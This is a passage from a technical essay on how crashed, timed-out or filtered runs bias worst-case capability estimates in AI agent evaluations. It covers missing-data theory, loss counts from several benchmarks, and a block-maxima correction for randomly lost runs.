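Several common corrections rely on the same conditions. In *Weighted Parameter Estimators of the Generalized Extreme Value Distribution* (2025), McVittie and Murphy note that earlier work on extremes used multiple imputation, which replaces each missing value with several plausible ones. They add that this method implicitly assumes the values are missing completely at random (MCAR) or missing at random (MAR).

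Confidence intervals require a stricter version of MAR. Seaman and colleagues distinguish between MAR holding for the losses that occurred and MAR holding for any losses that could have occurred. If no run in a batch crashes, the first condition holds trivially, even if strong runs are the most likely to crash. A confidence interval describes how an estimate would vary over repeated batches, so it requires the second condition.

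### How a richer log can turn MNAR into MAR

Whether losses are MAR depends on X, which the evaluator partly chooses. Suppose an agent makes an ordinary plan in 80 of 100 runs and an ambitious one in the other 20. The ambitious plan often succeeds but needs so much memory that half of these runs crash, regardless of how well they would have done.

| Plan | Runs started | Would score above 80 | Lost runs | Surviving runs above 80 |
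|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Ambitious | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 14 | 10 | 9 |

If the log does not record each run's plan, the evaluator sees 9 scores above 80 among 90 surviving runs, or 10%, when the true figure is 14%. The losses are MNAR because crashes removed 5 of the 14 strong runs (36%) but only 5 of the 86 others (6%). If the log does record the plan, the losses are MAR, because among runs with the same plan the chance of a crash does not depend on the score. The evaluator can then use the surviving runs to estimate that 5% of runs with ordinary plans and 50% of runs with ambitious plans score above 80. Applying these rates to all 80 ordinary and 20 ambitious runs gives 14 strong runs out of 100, which matches the true figure.

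Enders calls the first situation "MNAR by omission". The remedy is to include variables that predict both the loss and the score, as the plan does. A variable that predicts only the score makes estimates more precise without removing bias, and one that predicts only the loss does neither. In simulations Enders cites, leaving out a variable that had a 0.72 correlation with the incomplete one usually caused bias, while leaving out one with a 0.32 correlation often did little harm. In rare cases, adding a variable increases bias, for example when an unmeasured factor fully explains that variable's relationship with both the score and the loss.

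The log must also contain the variable for lost runs. If Inspect crashes before writing a run to disk, recording the plan in every surviving run does not help. Some runs with the same value of that variable must also survive. If all 20 ambitious runs had crashed, the log would show which kind of run was missing but contain no scores for estimating what those runs would have achieved.

### What score would a timed-out run have had?

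Defining Y as the score that a run "would have had" requires care. Little and Rubin's textbook *Statistical Analysis with Missing Data* illustrates the difficulty with surveys. People who refuse to report their income still have an income, so it makes sense to treat the value as missing, but people who express no preference between two candidates may really have none. If a machine failure interrupts a run, Y is the score that the same run would have reached on a machine that kept working. If a run hits a time or token limit, the definition of Y depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate.

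A run that reaches the limit has a valid score if the target is capability within that limit. If the target is capability with a larger limit, the score is missing, although the run's progress provides some information about it. When 30 of 100 runs reach the limit, no scores are missing for the first target and 30 are missing for the second. Asking whether time-outs are missing at random is therefore useful only after the evaluator has chosen a target.

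Clinical researchers have a similar rule. The US Food and Drug Administration's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) tells researchers to define precisely what they want to estimate before choosing a method. If a cancer patient switches treatment during a trial, the definition has to state how to treat the switch. If the trial ends before the patient's outcome is known, the outcome is missing data that the statistical analysis has to handle. A time-out in an AI evaluation is like the treatment switch if the evaluation is meant to estimate what the AI can do within the time limit. Otherwise, it is like the trial ending early, and the run's outcome is missing.

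Benchmarks commonly choose the first target. *Async-RBench* (2026), a test of agents that handle tasks asynchronously, scores runs that exhaust their budget under the normal rules. It repeats a run only when a documented infrastructure fault has made it unscorable. But a time-out does not always deserve a zero. In *Benchmarks as Software*, 11.8% of timed-out runs passed when the grader checked the state they had left.

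Restarts can make the two targets harder to tell apart. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents optimise programs, has an eight-hour limit and counts a time-out as the agent's failure. When infrastructure interrupts a run, a continuation may keep the session history but get a new eight-hour limit. In an earlier set of 91 continuations, ten took more than eight hours when combined with the runs they continued, so their scores partly reflect a longer limit than the stated one.

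*Accelerate Bench* also counts running out of memory as a failure, which makes sense if the memory limit is part of the task. But an evaluator concerned about an attacker whose computer has more memory should treat the score as missing.

For the second target, the evaluator must also specify the larger limit. Agents that know their budget may plan differently from the start, so extending a stopped run may not give the same result as a new run with more tokens. Sometimes a larger limit would not help. *MANGO Arena* (2026), a study of agents that manage a simulated supply chain, reports seven calls in which a DeepSeek model used its entire 12,000-token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no answer. According to the paper, a higher cap probably would not have fixed the problem, because the prompts were ordinary.

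### Causes of loss and what they imply

The table covers seven causes of loss. Its entries for limits and memory exhaustion apply when the evaluator has chosen a target under which the run's score is missing.

| Cause | What MAR requires | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine pre-emption (a cloud provider reclaims a rented machine) | The timing has nothing to do with what the run is doing, and the log shows the run's progress up to that point | Strong runs last longer and so face more risk, and the log does not show how far each run had got |
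| Provider outage | The outage affects all calls at that time equally, and the log has the time of each call | Long or frequent requests trigger the failure, and strong runs make more of them |
| Memory exhaustion from an ambitious plan | The log has the plan and memory use, and among similar runs survival does not depend on quality | The log has only an exit code, or every run with such a plan crashes |
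| Time limit | Among runs with the same recorded progress at the same time, those that later time out would have scored like those that finish | Runs time out because they follow a slower but better approach |
| Token limit | The same as for the time limit, with a log that counts all tokens, including hidden reasoning | The model reasons longest about its most promising ideas, and the log does not show this |
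| Refusal or safety filter | The log shows what triggered the block, and blocked runs would have scored like unblocked ones with similar content | The filter reacts to dangerous material that mainly successful runs produce |
| Grader failure on unusual output | The log has the features that caused the failure, such as format or length, and these explain any link with quality | Original solutions are both better and harder for the grader to process |

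Even a cause unrelated to what a run is doing can remove strong runs more often, because they last longer. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of how environments influence model behaviour, warns about errors spread evenly over model calls when a run's length is related to its score. Suppose each call has a 0.1% chance of ending the run. A run that needs 50 calls has a 95% chance of finishing, while one that needs 1,000 calls has a 37% chance. If longer runs score higher, these losses are not MCAR, but they can still be MAR because every run that reaches a given call has the same chance of failing there. An evaluator who knows the error rate and the length of each finished run can estimate how many similar runs were lost.

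Provider failures can also depend on the run. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* lists 105 additional attempts, and for 42 of them the recorded reason is a gateway time-out, an error that a server returns when another server takes too long to answer. Either an outage or a request that takes unusually long to process can cause this error. The paper measured how much successive versions of a harness improved scores on held-out games. When it dropped the seven series of versions in which an interruption or restart affected the first or last result, the average gain fell from 2.80 to 1.02. All seven had originally shown an improvement, and the paper concludes that this exclusion is not missing at random. Seven cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that discarding interrupted runs as if they were a random sample can substantially change an estimate.

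Some failures do not appear in the log as missing. In *MANGO Arena*'s first round, 22 of the DeepSeek model's 288 calls failed, as did 8 calls by GPT-6 Luna, which had hit a limit of 20 requests per minute. The simulation treated each failed call as an order of zero and recorded a rule violation by the agent. *MANGO Arena* recommends reporting decisions an agent never made separately from those it did. Without that separation, R is wrong, and no method for missing data can correct it.

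Researchers disagree about whether refusals are MCAR, and *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) treats them both ways. It simulates gaps in benchmark results and groups safety refusals with rate limits as external failures that are MCAR, but it also uses questions that trigger safety mechanisms as an example of losses that are not completely random. The second view is more plausible for dangerous-capability tests. An agent that has nearly finished a working exploit produces more alarming text than one that cannot find the server, so a filter that reads this text will block the first agent more often. The chance of loss therefore rises with the score. A transcript that ends at the block would show how far the agent had got and could bring the losses closer to MAR.

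With an eight-hour time limit, the log also has no scores for runs that needed more than eight hours. The evaluator can assume that runs that timed out would have scored like finished runs that had made similar progress after four hours. This may be wrong if the slow runs were attempting something more difficult.

Grader failures are usually the easiest to repair, because the output still exists and the evaluator can grade it again. An evaluator who sets the score to zero instead loses this opportunity. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of social behaviour in games, gives an episode zero if the agent's actions are missing or invalid, and describes this policy as conservative. *SpatialBench* also records a crash as a failure but flags it as missing, so other analysts can reverse that scoring decision.

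### What the data can test

An evaluator can test for MCAR by comparing the records of lost and surviving runs. If lost runs used much more memory on average, for example, then the losses are not MCAR. The standard test for several variables at once comes from Little (1988). Li (2013), in *Little’s Test of Missing Completely at Random*, explains how it works. It groups the cases by which values are missing and calculates

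d² = Σⱼ nⱼ (mⱼ − μⱼ)ᵀ Sⱼ⁻¹ (mⱼ − μⱼ).

For each group j, nⱼ is the number of cases, mⱼ is the vector of the group's averages for the variables it has, μⱼ is the vector of estimated overall averages for the same variables, and Sⱼ is their estimated covariance matrix. If the data are MCAR, the groups should differ only by chance, and d² approximately follows a chi-square distribution. An improbably large d² under that distribution is evidence against MCAR. When each run has one score and k fully recorded variables, the only two groups are the lost runs and the surviving runs. The test then compares their averages on the k variables and has k degrees of freedom.

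Passing the test is weak evidence for MCAR, especially when few runs are lost. Enders calculates that in a sample of 275 with half the values missing, such a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. For the same chance of detection, the difference must be 0.56 with a tenth of the values missing and, by the same calculation, about 0.9 with only ten values missing. The test also compares averages, so it can easily overlook a cause that removes only a few of the very best runs, the runs that matter for a maximum.

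Failing the test rules out MCAR but does not show whether the data are MAR or MNAR. Enders demonstrates this with simulated data on depression and perceived control over chronic pain. In one version, people with low perceived control were more likely to have a missing depression score, which is MAR because their level of perceived control is known. In another, severely depressed people were more likely to have a missing score, which is MNAR. In both, people with missing scores had significantly lower perceived control on average (17.2 against 23.3 in the first, 19.1 against 21.5 in the second). Similarly, if crashed runs used more memory than others, memory use alone may explain the crashes, or strong runs may crash for some other reason and happen to use more memory.

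Li also describes an extension that tests whether recorded covariates can explain the losses. In a fictional dataset of 371 blood tests, Little's test gave evidence against MCAR (p = 0.028), but the extended test found no evidence against losses depending only on weight, age and sex (p = 0.32). Each patient had at least two of the four measurements, so the extension could check whether the measurements related to the covariates in the same way across groups of patients with different measurements missing. The extension can't test lost runs when each run has a single score, because a lost run then has no data to compare and Li's formula gives zero degrees of freedom.

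### Why a better model cannot settle the question

An evaluator cannot, in general, tell whether lost runs are MAR or MNAR by fitting a model of each kind and seeing which describes the data better. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proved that for any MNAR model, there is a MAR model that fits the observed data exactly as well.

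The proof is easy to follow for lost runs. Any model of scores and losses has three parts for runs with record x:

1. The probability of loss, P(R = 0 | x).
2. The distribution of scores among surviving runs, f(y | x, R = 1).
3. The distribution of scores that lost runs would have had, f(y | x, R = 0).

The log provides evidence about the first two parts but none about the third. Any MNAR model can be made MAR, by definition, by keeping its first two parts and replacing the third with the second, so that lost runs have the same score distribution as surviving runs with the same record. The new model's fit is identical because the likelihood of the observed data integrates over the unseen scores, and any distribution integrates to 1. But the two models can imply very different true maxima.

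In practice, an MNAR model may still fit better than a particular MAR model, because analysts usually choose both from restricted families. Molenberghs and colleagues stress that such a comparison is only as reliable as the assumption that the chosen family is right. For example, suppose the observed maxima thin out above 70 points faster than they would under a GEV distribution with shape zero. Crashes among the strongest runs could explain this, but so could a negative shape, which would mean that the scores have an upper limit. Analysts could take the pattern as evidence of MNAR losses only if they had independent reasons to believe that the shape is zero.

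### Evidence from outside the data

Molenberghs and colleagues discuss a rare case in which the true value later became known. A month before Slovenia's independence vote in December 1990, a government survey asked people whether they supported independence and whether they would vote. Many answered "don't know". The goal was to estimate the share who would both attend and vote yes, because the authorities counted staying at home as a no. An analysis of only the people who answered yes or no to both questions gave 92.9%. A MAR analysis gave 89.2%, or 88.3% when it also used a related question about secession, and one MNAR model gave 78.2%. A set of nine models, most of them MNAR, gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. The actual share was 88.5%.

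The MAR estimates were therefore the most accurate, and Molenberghs and colleagues see this as support for using MAR as the main analysis. But the survey data alone could not have shown which estimates were most accurate, since several models fitted the data perfectly and gave different answers. The result also does not carry over to crashed runs, because there are good reasons why an agent's most ambitious runs might exhaust its memory, but no particular reason to expect nearly all undecided voters to favour one side.

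Evaluators can sometimes obtain a benchmark of their own by rerunning or regrading a sample of lost runs. Otherwise, they can look for evidence of what caused the losses. The cloud provider's records may show that it reclaimed a whole group of machines at once, or the harness's code may show what triggers a crash. *Propensity Inference* used this kind of evidence when about 6% of its samples failed. More than 95% of the error messages pointed to external infrastructure, such as a failure to fetch the key needed to call the model. The failures also clustered in time, with all new runs failing for a short period and then none. The paper concluded that most failures probably occurred before the model had produced any output, so they could not have depended on what it did.

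This is a good argument for a study of average behaviour, but a maximum is more sensitive to the few remaining cases. Up to 5% of the failures, or 0.3% of all samples, may have come from the evaluation environment, where a model's actions could have caused the crash. In a capability test with blocks of 20 runs, only about one run in 190, or 0.5%, exceeds the ten-block return level. If that 0.3% consisted entirely of runs above this level, the log would be missing more than half of such runs.

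## Which runs are lost in practice?

In published run counts, the share of lost runs ranges from under 1% to almost a third. The counts provide some information about why runs were lost. The bias in a worst-case estimate depends on whether the lost runs would have scored higher than the surviving runs of the same model on the same task, and the counts provide much less information about that. Most of the detailed counts come from coding benchmarks rather than tests of dangerous capabilities.

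### How many runs are lost

Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks at a computer's command line, such as compiling old software or cracking an archive's password. *Benchmarks as Software* audited version 2.0, which has 89 tasks, and released a repaired version 2.1. To see how agents fail, it sorted runs into passes, wrong answers and time-outs, and discarded the rest, roughly 27% of all runs. The discarded runs ended because of problems such as interruptions by the model's provider, authentication errors, sandbox crashes and set-up steps that took too long.

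If runs are lost at random, a 27% loss rate means that the best run in a block is missing from 27% of blocks, whatever the block size. The paper calls its filter conservative because it keeps infrastructure failures separate from the model's behaviour. That is sensible for comparing agents, but an evaluator who takes the maximum of the remaining runs assumes that no discarded run was better. The paper does not break the 27% down by agent or task.

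*Accelerate Bench* accounts for its runs in more detail. The score in this test of program optimisation is the percentage of the original running time that an agent saves. In version 1.0, eight agents attempted each of 32 tasks three times, which required 768 scored runs. Another 349 runs produced no usable result:

- 215 ended because calls to the model kept failing after every retry.
- 108 ended because the infrastructure cancelled them.
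- 18 hit a runtime error in the infrastructure.
- 8 had an indeterminate error, or a missing or faulty verdict from the grader.

The team set aside 78 more runs, mostly valid ones that it did not need. That makes 1,195 runs in all, with a loss rate of 29%. A continuation or a new run filled every slot in the final results, so the table of scores doesn't show that any run failed.

A low loss rate among planned runs can be hard to interpret. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared harnesses on a private set of coding tasks and graded 792 of 800 planned runs. The 1% loss rate does not show how many attempts those 792 results took.

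Loss rates also depend on the model's provider. *Accelerate Bench* ran four other agents once per task. On 16 of the 32 tasks, Kimi K3's scored run was a continuation of an interrupted one. This happened on one task for GLM-5.3 and on none for GPT-6 Astra. GLM-5.3 took more than twice as many steps per task as Kimi K3, so longer runs do not explain Kimi K3's higher rate. The reliability of each provider's service is a more likely explanation. If so, these losses were largely independent of what the agent was doing.

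Sometimes a task has no runs at all, so there is no observed maximum to correct. According to the research group Epoch AI, infrastructure trouble meant that OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 software repair problems in SWE-bench Verified.

### How benchmarks classify the same event

The counts above depend on what each benchmark regards as a lost run. The table compares the rules of two of them.

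| Event | *Benchmarks as Software* | *Accelerate Bench*, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs out of time | Grades the state it left | Grades the program it left |
| The run exhausts its memory | Discards the run if the sandbox crashes | Counts a failure by the agent |
| Calls to the model keep failing | Discards the run | Discards the run and replaces it |
| The provider's safety system stops the run | States no rule | Gives a score of zero |

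The two sets of results differ most clearly in how runs that exhaust memory are counted. If an agent crashes because it tries a method that needs too much memory, the run is missing from one set and scored as zero in the other. Neither rule recovers the score the method might have earned on a larger machine.

The score of one of the 16 agents in *Accelerate Bench* changes by about six points depending on how safety stops are counted. Anthropic's safety classifiers stopped three runs by Claude Opus 5.5 because they flagged cybersecurity or biology content. The tasks were to speed up a graph algorithm, a pulsar-search program and a plasma simulation. The model's average score is 59.4% if the three runs count as zeros, 65.6% if those tasks are left out, and 65.2% if the results of a sister model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, are used instead. *Accelerate Bench* notes that Vals AI reports two scores, one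 that includes a fallback model's work and one that counts refusals as failures, while Artificial Analysis treats an attempt that a fallback model completed like any other.

In a worst-case estimate, whether to count a filtered run as zero or as missing depends on the attacker. A zero may describe what someone using the public service can achieve in one attempt, because the same filter applies to them. The score is missing for an attacker who has a copy of the model's weights, since they can run the model without the filter.

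Benchmarks can also misclassify runs unintentionally. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined an airline customer service benchmark where a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on tasks involving the airline's database. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that did not trigger grading, so the benchmark graded only about half of its episodes and stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded the other half under the benchmark's own rule, the overall gap closed. In another case, a faulty check misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error. Liu recommends that leaderboards report the fraction of runs they graded, which would have exposed the airline problem.

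Even a grader that works correctly can fail a good run by chance. *Accelerate Bench* graded 173 finished programs by two agents two more times each. Ten passed once and failed once. Seven of those exceeded the permitted numerical error in one grading, and the other three failed to run in one. Speeding up a simulation can involve rounding or reordering calculations, so some of the fastest programs may have errors close to the permitted limit, but the paper doesn't test this.

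### Anthropic's experiment with resource limits

Rerunning the same agent on the same tasks with a looser limit is more informative than comparing loss rates between benchmarks, which cannot show what the lost runs would have scored. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes such an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with six settings ranging from strict enforcement of each task's specified resources to no cap.

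ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the experiment, distinguishes between the amount of memory the system guarantees a run and the hard limit at which it kills the run. If the two are equal, a brief spike in memory use is enough to end a run that would otherwise have stayed within its allowance.

Scores at the tightest and most generous settings differed by 6 percentage points, which is often more than the gap between the leading models on a public ranking. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). An unofficial summary, also titled *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, gives infrastructure error rates of 5.8% under strict enforcement, 2.1% at three times the specified resources and 0.5% without a cap.

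Giving the agents up to about three times the specified resources mainly prevented crashes, and most of the runs that had crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, ZenML reports, the agents began to solve tasks they could not solve before.

Error rates fell by 5.3 points between the two extremes, so prevented crashes could explain at most 5.3 points of the 6-point gain, and only if every one had become a pass. If fewer than half did, as the finding about doomed runs suggests, they explain less than 2.7 points. Sampling error makes these figures approximate, but much of the gain probably came from runs that had not crashed under the tighter limits. In such a run, the system may have killed a single command, leaving the agent to fall back on a weaker method and finish with a valid failing score.

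A tight memory limit can also lower the scores of runs that survive, even though no values are missing from their logs. If the evaluator wants to know what an attacker with a bigger machine could do, correcting only for the 5.8% of runs that crashed would not account for this effect.

*Benchmarks as Software* cites a similar case. The Chinese company Z.ai repaired the software environments of all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks without changing what the tasks required. It installed a standard utility whose absence had crashed the agent. On one task, builds that used every visible processor core had run out of memory, so Z.ai capped the number of cores visible to programs. The environment repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

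That rise shows that the faults had turned some successes into failures, but not that they had disproportionately affected the model's better runs. If 9.5% of runs had crashed at random and counted as failures, the repaired score of 57.9% would have fallen to 52.4%. If fewer runs had crashed, the same drop would mean that the crashes had fallen disproportionately on runs that would have passed. Telling these cases apart requires the crash rate, but *Benchmarks as Software* gives only the two scores.

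### Do weaker models lose more runs?

Time-outs are more common among weak agents. In *Benchmarks as Software*, the weakest agents timed out more often than they submitted a wrong answer. This happened when Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's own simple harness, ran Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 31B, Kimi K2.6 or GPT 5.4 mini.

Some of these agents were slow rather than incapable. With the standard time limit, GPT 5.4 mini scored about 30 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. With a limit 32 times as long, the gap shrank to 5 points. The gap for the larger GPT 5.4, about 20 points at the standard limit, closed. The small Qwen models still ran out of time on some tasks at the longest limit, and their results levelled off below those of the stronger models.

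The harness can also determine how runs fail. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each harness had its own typical failure, largely the same for both models. Failures in OpenHands-SDK often involved checking the work or reaching the turn limit, agents in OpenCode tended to idle in a loop until time ran out, and agents in Goose typically failed through faulty reasoning. The number of tokens per solved task differed up to 40-fold between harnesses, although the same model's pass rate differed by at most 8 points. A token limit that never affects one harness could therefore cut off most successful runs in another.

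Other causes of lost runs affect strong models. In *Accelerate Bench*, Anthropic's safety system stopped three runs, all by the agent with the second-highest score. Refusals kept UK AISI from judging one model's ability in its cybersecurity tests. After Terminal-Bench adjusted its time and memory limits for version 4.0, most of the remaining errors were refusals or replies that exceeded the output limit. As evaluators fix ordinary faults, a growing share of lost runs may come from causes that depend on what the model writes.

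These comparisons between models do not establish the direction of the bias for any single model. In the following invented example, two models each attempt a task 100 times, and a run is strong if it scores above 80 or would have without an interruption.

| Model | Lost runs | Strong runs among them | Surviving runs | Strong runs among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 40 | 4 (10%) | 60 | 3 (5%) |
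| Stronger | 10 | 6 (60%) | 90 | 36 (40%) |
| Both together | 50 | 10 (20%) | 150 | 39 (26%) |

When the models are pooled, the lost runs look weaker than the surviving ones because most of the lost runs come from the weaker model. Within each model, however, a lost run was more likely to be strong than a surviving one. An evaluator who relied on the pooled figures in the bottom row would conclude that the observed maxima were reasonably safe estimates of worst-case capability, even though crashes had removed more than half of the weaker model's strong runs. Pooling easy and hard tasks can mislead in the same way, because hard tasks produce both more time-outs and lower scores.

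### Would the lost runs have scored higher?

The available evidence on time limits consists of pass rates among runs that hit the limit. *Benchmarks as Software* found that 11.8% of these runs passed when graded. Arjmandi found passing solutions in 22 of 81 such runs (27%). Between 49% and 56% of all runs passed in Arjmandi's two main comparisons, so the runs that hit the limit did worse than average.

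That is weak evidence that they were worse runs. They were still in progress when they hit the limit. The 27% counts only those that had already written a working solution, and others might have written one with another hour. The figures also pool several models and many tasks, so they have the same problem as the bottom row of the invented table.

The extended time limits in *Benchmarks as Software* come closer to an answer. With more time, GPT 5.4's score in its slower harness caught up with its score in the faster one by about 20 points. If the score in the faster harness did not fall, roughly a fifth of the runs in the slower harness must have failed for lack of time. So time-outs can remove many potential successes even for a single model and harness. It is still unknown whether, on a given task, the slow runs were better than the fast ones. The runs with the longest limit could settle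 this, because nearly all of them finished. For each model and task, one could compare the scores of runs that finished within the original limit with those of runs that took longer. The paper instead plots how many tasks each agent solves as the limit grows, which does not separate the effect of slow runs from that of hard tasks.

Which runs are lost may differ between harnesses, as Golev's idle loops suggest. A run that does nothing until it times out is unlikely to have been the best in its block. If most of an evaluator's time-outs are of this kind, the observed maximum may be nearly right, but it may be far too low if most are long, productive attempts like those of GPT 5.4. The evaluator could usually tell which kind they are from the last few steps of each transcript.

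Three repaired Terminal-Bench tasks allow a small comparison for memory limits, because the repairs changed only the tasks' time or memory allowances. The pass rate, averaged over all agents, rose from 75.0% to 86.7% on the password-cracking task, from 15.0% to 18.3% on a task that involves writing a very short program, and from 8.3% to 10.0% on a parallel-computing task. Increases would be expected if tight limits had removed successes, but the last two are small enough to be chance.

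There is also some evidence that ambitious methods score higher. In *Accelerate Bench*, runs that used parallel or vectorised code, which performs many calculations at once, scored 8.9 points higher than runs of the same model on the same task that did not (95% interval 1.9 to 17.0). Such methods can be sensitive to the machine. In one run, the agent's program took 11 minutes with default settings because it detected all 192 processor cores of the host computer, but 1.5 seconds when restricted to four threads. An agent that failed to notice this could easily run out of time even with an excellent program. However, the paper does not report that parallel methods led to more lost runs, and about 88% of the runs that used them produced a correct program, a similar share to the other leading technique.

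The safety stops give a rough idea of how high a lost run might have scored. The averages in *Accelerate Bench* imply that Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved about 62% of the running time on the three tasks where Claude Opus 5.5 has a zero. Opus might have done better or worse, but it had only one run per task, so there are no surviving runs on those tasks to compare with.

*Accelerate Bench* also measured the standard deviation of scores across repeated runs of the same agent on the same task, which averaged between 6.9 and 13.2 points, depending on the agent. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 runs exceeds the second best by 0.46 standard deviations on average, so losing the best run would lower the maximum by about 3 to 6 points. The loss would be greater on tasks where a rare strategy scores far above the usual ones.

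Anthropic found that most crashed runs would have failed anyway. This comes closest to a direct answer, though for only one cause of loss, and it suggests that crashes at tight limits mainly affect weak runs. But a maximum can still depend on the few exceptions, as with the failures in *Propensity Inference*. Suppose a model attempts a very hard task 500 times and 29 runs crash, which matches the 5.8% in Anthropic's strictest setting. If 28 of the 29 would have failed and the other would have been the only success in the whole set, Anthropic's finding still holds, but the evaluator reports that the model cannot do the task.

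## What can be recovered when runs are lost at random?

Random crashes tend to lower the observed maximum because fewer runs contribute to it, though they do not bias the average score of the surviving runs. If F(x) is the probability that a single run scores x or less, and only nᵢ of the n runs in a block survive, the observed maximum is x or less with probability F(x)^nᵢ. This is larger than F(x)ⁿ, the probability if every run had survived, for any score x that some runs exceed and others do not.

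For pass-or-fail tasks, random crashes are easy to correct for. A model that passes a task in 5% of runs has a 40% chance of at least one pass in ten runs, but only a 30% chance if three of the ten crash. Random crashes do not bias the pass rate, so the evaluator can estimate the pass rate p from the runs that finished and calculate the chance of at least one pass as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n includes the runs that crashed.

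For graded scores, if a share s of the runs in every block survives, the observed maximum exceeds a high score about s times as often as the true maximum does. With 29% of runs missing, as in *Accelerate Bench*, the apparent 100-block return level is therefore the 71-block level. In the invented task with location 60 and scale 8, this lowers the estimate by about 1, 3 and 7 points for shapes of −0.2, 0 and 0.2, respectively. These errors are modest compared with the uncertainty about the shape. Random loss does more harm when it leaves a few blocks with hardly any runs.

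### Ignoring the losses or discarding blocks

Environmental statisticians have mostly discarded years with too much missing data and treated the rest as complete. Chok (2026), in *Bayesian Inference for Spatial Extremes*, accepts a year of weather data if at least 70% of its days are valid, then uses the observed maximum unchanged. Jones, Svensson and Stewart (2007), in *Use of values of maximum rainfall for incomplete records*, describe a 75% rule in British rainfall analysis. The UK's National River Flow Archive (NRFA) instead restores an incomplete year only if its maximum ranks in the top 37% for that station. A high recorded maximum is more likely to be the year's true maximum, but choosing years by their maxima can itself introduce bias.

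Ignoring the losses leaves the downward bias in place. Discarding incomplete blocks reduces it, but the estimate then rests on fewer maxima, and those from any incomplete blocks that remain are still biased. *Comparison of methods for analysis of extremes when records are fragmented* (Clarke, de Paiva and Bertacchi Uvo, 2009) used 484 rainfall records from the Amazon basin to compare both practices with a method from *Plotting positions via maximum-likelihood for a non-standard situation* (Jones, 1997), which allows for the missing share of each year and the season of the gaps. Using only complete years made the standard error of the hundred-year rainfall 1.25 times as large as under Jones's method, equivalent to losing about a third of the data. Treating years with less than 20% missing as complete made it 1.06 times as large, but this understates the error from that practice because a standard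 error does not include bias.

An AI evaluator who discarded incomplete blocks would lose far more data. If each run has a 10% chance of crashing, only 12% of blocks of 20 runs are complete. At a 29% loss rate, only about one block in a thousand is complete.

Unlike weather records, runs of one task under fixed settings have no natural order, so under MCAR the evaluator can pool the surviving runs and regroup them into new, full blocks. If 60 of 600 runs crash, the other 540 make 27 complete blocks of 20, whereas keeping only the original complete blocks would leave three or four out of 30. Regrouping needs no formula, and it removes the uneven block sizes that an outage can cause. It isn't possible when the evaluator has only the best score and the number of valid runs from each block, as may happen with published results. It is also unsuitable when each block must have a particular make-up,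 such as one run of each of 20 tasks. In those cases the evaluator has to correct the block maxima directly.

### Adjusting for the number of surviving runs

Emma Simpson and Paul Northrop, statisticians at University College London, set out such a correction in *Accounting for missing data when modelling block maxima*, which they released in December 2025 and published in the journal *Environmetrics* in 2026. It starts from the assumption that the maximum of a full block follows a GEV distribution G. For a block with nᵢ survivors,

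P(observed maximum ≤ z) = F(z)^nᵢ = [F(z)ⁿ]^(nᵢ/n) ≈ G(z)^(nᵢ/n).

Let s = nᵢ/n. Raising the GEV formula to the power s multiplies the term inside the exponential by s:

G(z)^s = exp{−s[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}.

The factor s can move inside the square bracket if it becomes s^(−ξ), because raising s^(−ξ) to the power −1/ξ gives s again. Rearranging the bracket then produces another GEV distribution with the same shape ξ and a new location and scale:

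μᵢ = μ + (σ/ξ)(s^ξ − 1) and σᵢ = σs^ξ if ξ ≠ 0,

μᵢ = μ + σ log s and σᵢ = σ if ξ = 0.

The next table applies these formulas to the invented task. Each cell gives the location, with the scale in brackets.

| Surviving runs out of 20 | Shape −0.2 | Shape 0 | Shape 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60.0 (8.0) | 60.0 (8.0) | 60.0 (8.0) |
| 18 | 59.1 (8.2) | 59.2 (8.0) | 59.2 (7.8) |
| 10 | 54.1 (9.2) | 54.5 (8.0) | 54.8 (7.0) |
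| 3 | 41.5 (11.7) | 44.8 (8.0) | 47.4 (5.5) |

Losing two runs has little effect, but losing 17 lowers the location parameter by 13 to 18 points. When the shape parameter is negative, random losses make scores near the distribution's upper limit rarer, but the limit itself, μ − σ/ξ, is the same for every s.

The adjustment adds no parameters. The evaluator still estimates only μ, σ and ξ, which describe a full block, by maximising the log-likelihood

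ℓ(μ, σ, ξ) = Σ log g(mᵢ) − Σ (1 − nᵢ/n) log G(mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the observed maximum of block i and g is the density of G. The first sum is the ordinary GEV log-likelihood. The second is zero for complete blocks. For an incomplete block, it favours parameter values under which mᵢ would be low for a full block, and it does so more strongly the more runs are missing. The return levels then come from the usual formula with the fitted μ, σ and ξ.

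The method needs three numbers for each block: the highest surviving score, the number of surviving runs and the number of runs started. The number started can be the hardest to get, because some crashed runs leave no entry in the log. An evaluator who counts log entries will mistake such a block for a complete one and make no correction. The launch plan or the scheduler's records are a safer source.

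*evmissing* (Northrop and Simpson, 2026) is free R software that implements the method. Users can turn off the adjustment, or discard blocks with more than a chosen share of missing values, to see how much either choice changes the result. For its diagnostic plots, the software converts each observed maximum to its equivalent for a full block, which means adding σ log(n/nᵢ) when the shape parameter is zero. The method requires that values go missing completely at random and that the raw data are independent and identically distributed, which the manual describes as "strong assumptions".

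### How well the adjustment works on simulated data

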